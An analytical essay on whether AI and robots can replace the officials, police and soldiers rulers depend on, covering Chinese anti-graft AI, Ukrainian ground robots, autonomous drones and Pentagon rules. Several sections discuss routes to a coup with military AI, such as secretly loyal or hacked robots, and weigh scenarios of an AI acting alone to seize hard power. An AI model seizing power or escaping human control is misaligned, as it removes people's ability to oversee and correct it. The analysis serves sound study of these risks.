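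The system also gave more work to discipline officers, who spent many hours labelling examples of suspicious behaviour to train it. They had to verify each result because the system could not explain its results well. Officials were unwilling to hand over data, though an inspector said they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". By February 2019 some local governments, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, had switched the system off. Elsewhere officials were questioning whether any law allowed a machine to search their records.

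China still uses AI to look for corruption. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that eight government agencies have since told authorities to use AI to look for bid-rigging in public contracts. In Zhejiang province, software flagged problems in several tenders, and the local anti-graft agency detained an administrator who had taken bribes from bidders. An agency employee said there were too many tenders to examine them all, and that people followed up the software's leads step by step. In a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Stefanie Kam describes a case in which the language model DeepSeek traced a bribery network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, work that would have taken three months by hand. She gives no source for those figures.

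Weber thinks this kind of supervision is giving China's leaders a clearer picture of the country, because career interests don't distort camera footage as they do local officials' reports. Anastasopoulos and Lian, however, expect officials to suppress alerts when their superiors want calm and to inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. Both could be right, since a mayor cannot easily fake the video from a city square, but his staff may still decide which alerts count as serious.

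### Plans for automated government

Much of the administrative automation that governments have described is still only planned. The Emirati and Russian statements that AI could take over about half of government are not evidence that it has replaced any official.

Some Chinese cities have gone further, but mostly with modest tasks. Weber reports that Hangzhou uses chatbots as digital "civil servants" to answer residents' questions about administrative matters. Some Chinese courts use software to read case files, and in January 2019 a Shanghai court used a software assistant to record a hearing and check testimonies for discrepancies. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first cities chosen to use it. For now, people set its goals and approve crucial decisions.

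Weber describes a hypothetical case in which a police officer tells a single AI "superagent" to make sure that a protest does not recur. Other agents then identify everyone who took part, restrict their travel, and message their friends telling them to keep away. Weber also reports that Chinese police follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders", though they could easily abandon it.

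Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck shows why a trial may never lead to fewer staff. Testing before its full launch showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship. The city had let outside evaluators examine the system, and it published the results of the pilot. Sania and colleagues studied six systems, and SlimmeCheck was the only one that officials formally dismantled. The four still in use were all gaining users or territory.

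### Who still enforces

Enforcement has changed least. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who credits the Chinese Communist Party's survival more to millions of informers and spies than to cameras or AI. Chinese police still inspect internet cafés and visit dissidents. In Iran, cameras detect women who break the rules on covering their hair, but many women still break them. When millions protested in January 2026, the government relied on live ammunition and foreign militias. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, more than 30,000 people may have died.

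Software can enforce a decision without an officer when the punishment is losing access to something. In 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest against rural banks in Henan that had frozen their accounts. Changing the codes took only a few officials, while stopping the depositors at stations and on roads would have taken many police officers.

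Whether AI reduces police work therefore depends on how carefully the police check its leads and how they punish people. The table uses the same 10,098 leads and assumes, as in an earlier example, that a team of four officers can make two arrests a day. It also assumes that a two-hour check always clears the innocent and that an officer works 20 days a month.

| How the police handle the leads | Officers needed to check for a month | Officers needed to arrest for a month |
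|---|---|---|
| Two-hour check, then arrest the organisers | 135 | 10 |
| 20-second check, then arrest everyone | Fewer than 1 | About 1,000 |
| 20-second check, then block everyone's travel | Fewer than 1 | None |

Careful checking takes a lot of work, but it spares the police about 10,000 arrests. Without it, they need seven times as many officers overall, because they also have to arrest people who were never a threat. On the evidence so far, AI has replaced people mostly in watching, and it has often given more work to those who decide and enforce. It has also let rulers supervise their officials more closely, though officials have sometimes stopped this.

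AI comes close to replacing people altogether only in the last row, and that use needs no better AI than China already had in 2022. A ruler who does not care about mistakes can use it to punish 10,000 people with a handful of staff. But blocking travel is a mild punishment compared with prison, and it works only on people who depend on services the state controls. Imprisoning opponents still requires people to arrest them.

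## Whether machines can replace soldiers and police

One official with a database can block a protester from travelling, but jailing him takes police officers, and clearing a parliament building takes soldiers. If machines could do the work of police and soldiers, a ruler would no longer need some of the people best placed to stop him. Nobody has yet tried a coup with robots, so the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, what armies and police forces are buying, and the rules armies write for their weapons.

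### Four routes to a coup with military AI

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to turn military AI against a government. In two of them, an army's robots are built to be loyal, either openly to one commander or secretly to somebody outside the chain of command.

A plotter could also hack robots that were loyal to the government. In one invented scenario, a president whose legislature opposes him breaks into many military systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Such an attack would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the army's weapons, because they might all share the same flaws.

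All of this requires an army that has already handed much of its fighting to AI. A plotter could avoid that requirement by building his own force in secret, though this is the most remote of the four routes. Davidson and colleagues imagine a president who abuses procurement rules to equip a personal guard, and a chief executive whose robot workforce makes thousands of tiny drones to attack officials when the government tries to break up his company.

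The force needed for a coup could be small. Davidson and colleagues cite the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s. But French troops put him back in office within days, so a small force succeeds only while nobody stronger intervenes. A plotter's robots would have to hold a few buildings for some hours and look convincing enough to keep the rest of the army from intervening.

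### How autonomous the weapons are

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with no soldiers on the battlefield. According to Palladium's *War by Other Means* (2026), ground robots with machine guns advanced alongside drones carrying grenades and rifles, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. Soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere, so the brigade still needed people, and any pilot could have refused. But a pilot watching a screen may find it easier to fire on a crowd than a rifleman would.

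Ukraine has since used ground robots on a much larger scale, mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Gazeta.Ru's *«Роботы-убийцы». Могут ли наземные дроны полностью заменить солдат ВСУ?* (2026), a Russian article drawing on The Independent and Defense News, reports that Ukraine planned to order 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, twice the 2025 figure. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the robots carried out more than 9,000 missions in March. Some assault brigades planned to replace about 30% of their infantry with robots. A robot can carry 200 to 600 kilograms and a soldier about 20, so one robot's trip can replace ten to thirty trips on foot.

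People still control most of these robots remotely, according to both Palladium and Regnum's *Война роботов*, a commentary from a Russian news agency. The commentary adds that operators have to stay fairly close because their communications have limited range. It also describes a video in which a swarm of attack drones stops a massed assault by Ukrainian ground robots, but the video came from military channels on Telegram, so it is weak evidence about the battle.

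Both armies jam radio signals, so some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which limits their range. Another solution is to let the drone steer itself. Fox News' *Pentagon’s AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military*, an opinion piece by a writer who spent decades at the Pentagon, cites reports that AI guidance can raise the share of drone strikes that hit from 10–20% to as much as 70–80%. An army needs about 667 drones to make 100 hits at a 15% hit rate, but about 133 at 75%. AI steering alone could therefore cut launches by four-fifths, and much of the need for crews, even if a person still chose every target.

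Some drones also choose their own targets. Palladium reports that both sides have deployed fully autonomous drones and that these have killed soldiers. Chalk's *Robotics Age Arrives* cites a New York Times investigation of an autonomous Russian drone that picked out a petrol station in July 2026 and killed three civilians nearby. Most commanders would want a more reliable weapon, but a ruler who only wanted to frighten people off the streets might accept such mistakes.

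It is hard to say how common these weapons are, partly because, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a pilot aims a drone at a truck and the drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres, some people would call it autonomous and others would not. For a coup, it matters most whether the weapon would still work if the person who normally launches it walked away, and most of today's drones would not.

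American forces have also used AI for work that comes before shooting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US military's Central Command used Claude in its operation against Iran, through Maven, a platform made by the software company Palantir. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. Aircraft can destroy a ministry but cannot occupy it, so better targeting would do little for a coup plotter who needs to control the building and the officials inside it.

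### The people behind unmanned weapons

Unmanned aircraft still need many people. A single MQ-9, a large American drone, needed more than 180, including pilots, sensor operators, launch crews and analysts, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *Keeping the Drone Swarm Alive*. Andreessen Horowitz is an investment firm with an interest in defence start-ups, but it also cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. That office found that shortages of spare parts and skilled maintainers were already leaving fewer American weapons fit for use. AI can do some of the analysts' work, but people still have to repair the aircraft.

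Upkeep matters much less during a coup than afterwards. Suppose a robot can patrol for four hours before it needs four hours to charge, and one technician can look after 20 robots during a shift. A plotter who wants 500 robots around a parliament for four hours can charge them beforehand and do without technicians during the patrol.

To keep 500 robots on a city's streets day and night, a ruler would need 1,000 robots and about 210 technicians, enough for 50 on each of three shifts if each technician has two days off a week. For 100 cities, he would need 21,000 technicians. Keeping 500 police officers on the same streets would take about 2,100 officers per city, or 210,000 for all 100. The robots would cut the workforce by nine-tenths, but the ruler would still depend on the technicians. The technicians would have fewer reasons to refuse orders than the police, because they would never face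 a crowd.

### What robots do for the police

Arresting someone is harder for a machine than attacking them. A battlefield robot succeeds if it destroys its target, but a police robot has to restrain a struggling person without killing them, then get them down the stairs and into a car.

Police have used robots mostly to watch people or to go where officers would be in danger. In Dallas in 2016, officers killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remotely operated bomb-disposal robot. In 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision about a week later after protests. In 2023, New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot, accompanied by officers, in the Times Square subway station and withdrew it after a few months.

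Chalk mentions humanoid robots that run faster than Usain Bolt, but an arrest involves more than catching the suspect. He also describes Physical Intelligence, a start-up that wants to build a single AI able to control any robot. Developers train such systems to find their way around homes, which vary widely. A police robot would need that ability and would also have to cope with someone fighting back.

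Armed drones can already attack a crowd, so a government that is willing to kill can more easily replace its forces with machines. Machines may therefore replace the people who shoot before they replace the people who make arrests. That would be dangerous for protest movements, because units that refused to fire on a crowd have sometimes brought down a ruler.

### Why seizing power is harder than it sounds

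Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many AI safety researchers suggest. He once commanded a company responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters. His argument concerns AI that acts on its own. He says such an AI would have to want power, be able to defeat or deter armies, and find people careless enough to let it. It would then have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or use threats or persuasion to make commanders stand down.

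Steckler doubts that the US military will hand over enough control for this to work. More than 2 million troops operate equipment that is mostly under guard and disconnected from the internet. He writes that AI agents in full control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of his company's equipment. Soldiers still have to switch on small drones and load larger ones onto catapults. The military also replaces old technology slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

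A president already commands the people who guard and operate the weapons, so he avoids some of these obstacles. The head of an AI company has no such authority and faces nearly all of them. The table sorts the obstacles, along with upkeep and holding territory, by who is trying to take power.

| Obstacle | AI acting alone | Head of an AI company | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting power | Uncertain | None, if he wants it | None, if he wants it |
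| Weapons under guard and offline | Serious | Serious | Small, because his own troops guard them |
| Crews who launch and drive the machines | Serious | Serious | Serious, because crews can refuse |
| Slow replacement of old equipment | Serious | Serious | Smaller, because a few units may be enough |
| Persuading the rest of the army to stand aside | Serious | Serious | Smaller, because he can order it |
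| Maintenance and supplies | Serious | Serious | Small for a night, serious for years |
| Holding territory | Serious | Serious | Serious if the police and army will not help |

Steckler accepts that each obstacle could be overcome, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone would overcome all of them. If there were six, each with an independent 50% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all six would be under 2%. A president who could skip three of them would have a 12.5% chance. These numbers are invented, and real obstacles are not independent. A war, for example, would make an army both buy robots faster and test them less.

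Replacing soldiers slowly may also protect less against a coup than Steckler suggests, because a plotter needs only a few units near the capital. And armies can change quickly under pressure, as Ukraine's has. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the Pentagon requested $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget, 240 times the previous year's amount. This is only a request, but it is larger than the Marine Corps' whole budget.

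The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that the defence secretary announced the plan on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leaders of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt issued the memo two months later. Combatant commanders answer to the defence secretary and the president, so the command could put many autonomous weapons under very few people. But *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) describes it as focused on developing weapons, so it may end up directing few of them.

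### Replacing commanders a ruler does not trust

A ruler may fear his generals more than his soldiers. An August 2026 study in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, links the recent purges of China's senior officers to the military's enthusiasm for AI.

In January 2026 China announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, remains. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the military's key posts have permanent holders. In one study's interpretation, the purges express Xi's distrust of his commanders, and he hopes machines will make up for their absence.

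The author searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the military's official newspaper, to find out what the military tells its readers. The counts below come from about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number of articles that mentioned AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 to 153.

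The study concludes that the newspaper insists more often on human authority as it writes more about AI. But the share of all the AI articles that did so rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI with command also roughly tripled over the same years, so most of the rise reflects greater coverage of that subject.

The article counts come from searches for keywords and nearby phrases, not from reading and classifying each article. A search for "human-in-the-loop" might therefore pick up an article that only explained American practice. The newspaper also prints only what the military authorities approve, so its articles cannot show what officers privately believe. The paper reasonably treats the counts only as evidence of the position the institution has repeatedly endorsed.

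On paper, that position rules out replacing commanders with machines, because only a person can bear the responsibility of war. Neither the counts nor the purges show that Xi is using AI in place of the generals he removed, but he could do so without contradicting the newspaper. According to the study, operational authority increasingly runs through Xi and his personal staff. If AI sorted the reports and drafted the options for that staff, Xi would still make the final decision as the human commander.

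He would also have to trust officers' reports. Another analyst, Rob Pierce, expects the purges to make officers so afraid of visible failure that they stage scripted exercises and exaggerate how ready their units are. An AI system working from those reports would repeat the exaggerations.

### Whether the rules limit the commander

American rules also leave open which human has to decide. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them. The deputy defence secretary, whom the president appoints, can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

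In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future. A human now initiates each action, but the chapter predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

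Suppose a president orders 300 armed drones to close the legislature. If each drone has its own pilot, 300 people can refuse. If each officer monitors 100 drones while software initiates their actions, only three can. If the drones take the order directly from the president, nobody else can refuse, but a human has still made the decision. A rule that requires human judgement therefore restrains a commander-in-chief only if it also keeps many other people involved, and the directive sets no minimum number of people.

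The Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines unevenly. In a GAO report of 14 October 2026, described by KJZZ, officials answered questions about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the principles come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

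A president can also replace the rules. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that a June 2026 memorandum rescinded the previous national security memorandum on AI. The new memorandum directs agencies to make sure their AI is "steerable and controllable" and prohibits using it for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Keeping AI controllable guards against systems acting on their own, but a president planning a coup would also want AI to be controllable.

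International principles have a similar limit. Chalk lists several that the United Nations published in 2019, including that people cannot transfer accountability to machines and that weapons need a responsible human chain of command. These principles rest on the law of armed conflict, which would not normally apply if a president used robots against his own legislature in peacetime. The country's constitution would forbid this, but the robots would obey the constitution only if somebody had built them to.

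Davidson and colleagues propose limiting how many weapons one person can direct. If no officer could control more than 50 armed drones, a president who wanted to use a force of 300 would need six officers to agree. The limit would work only if the drones rejected orders sent directly by the president.
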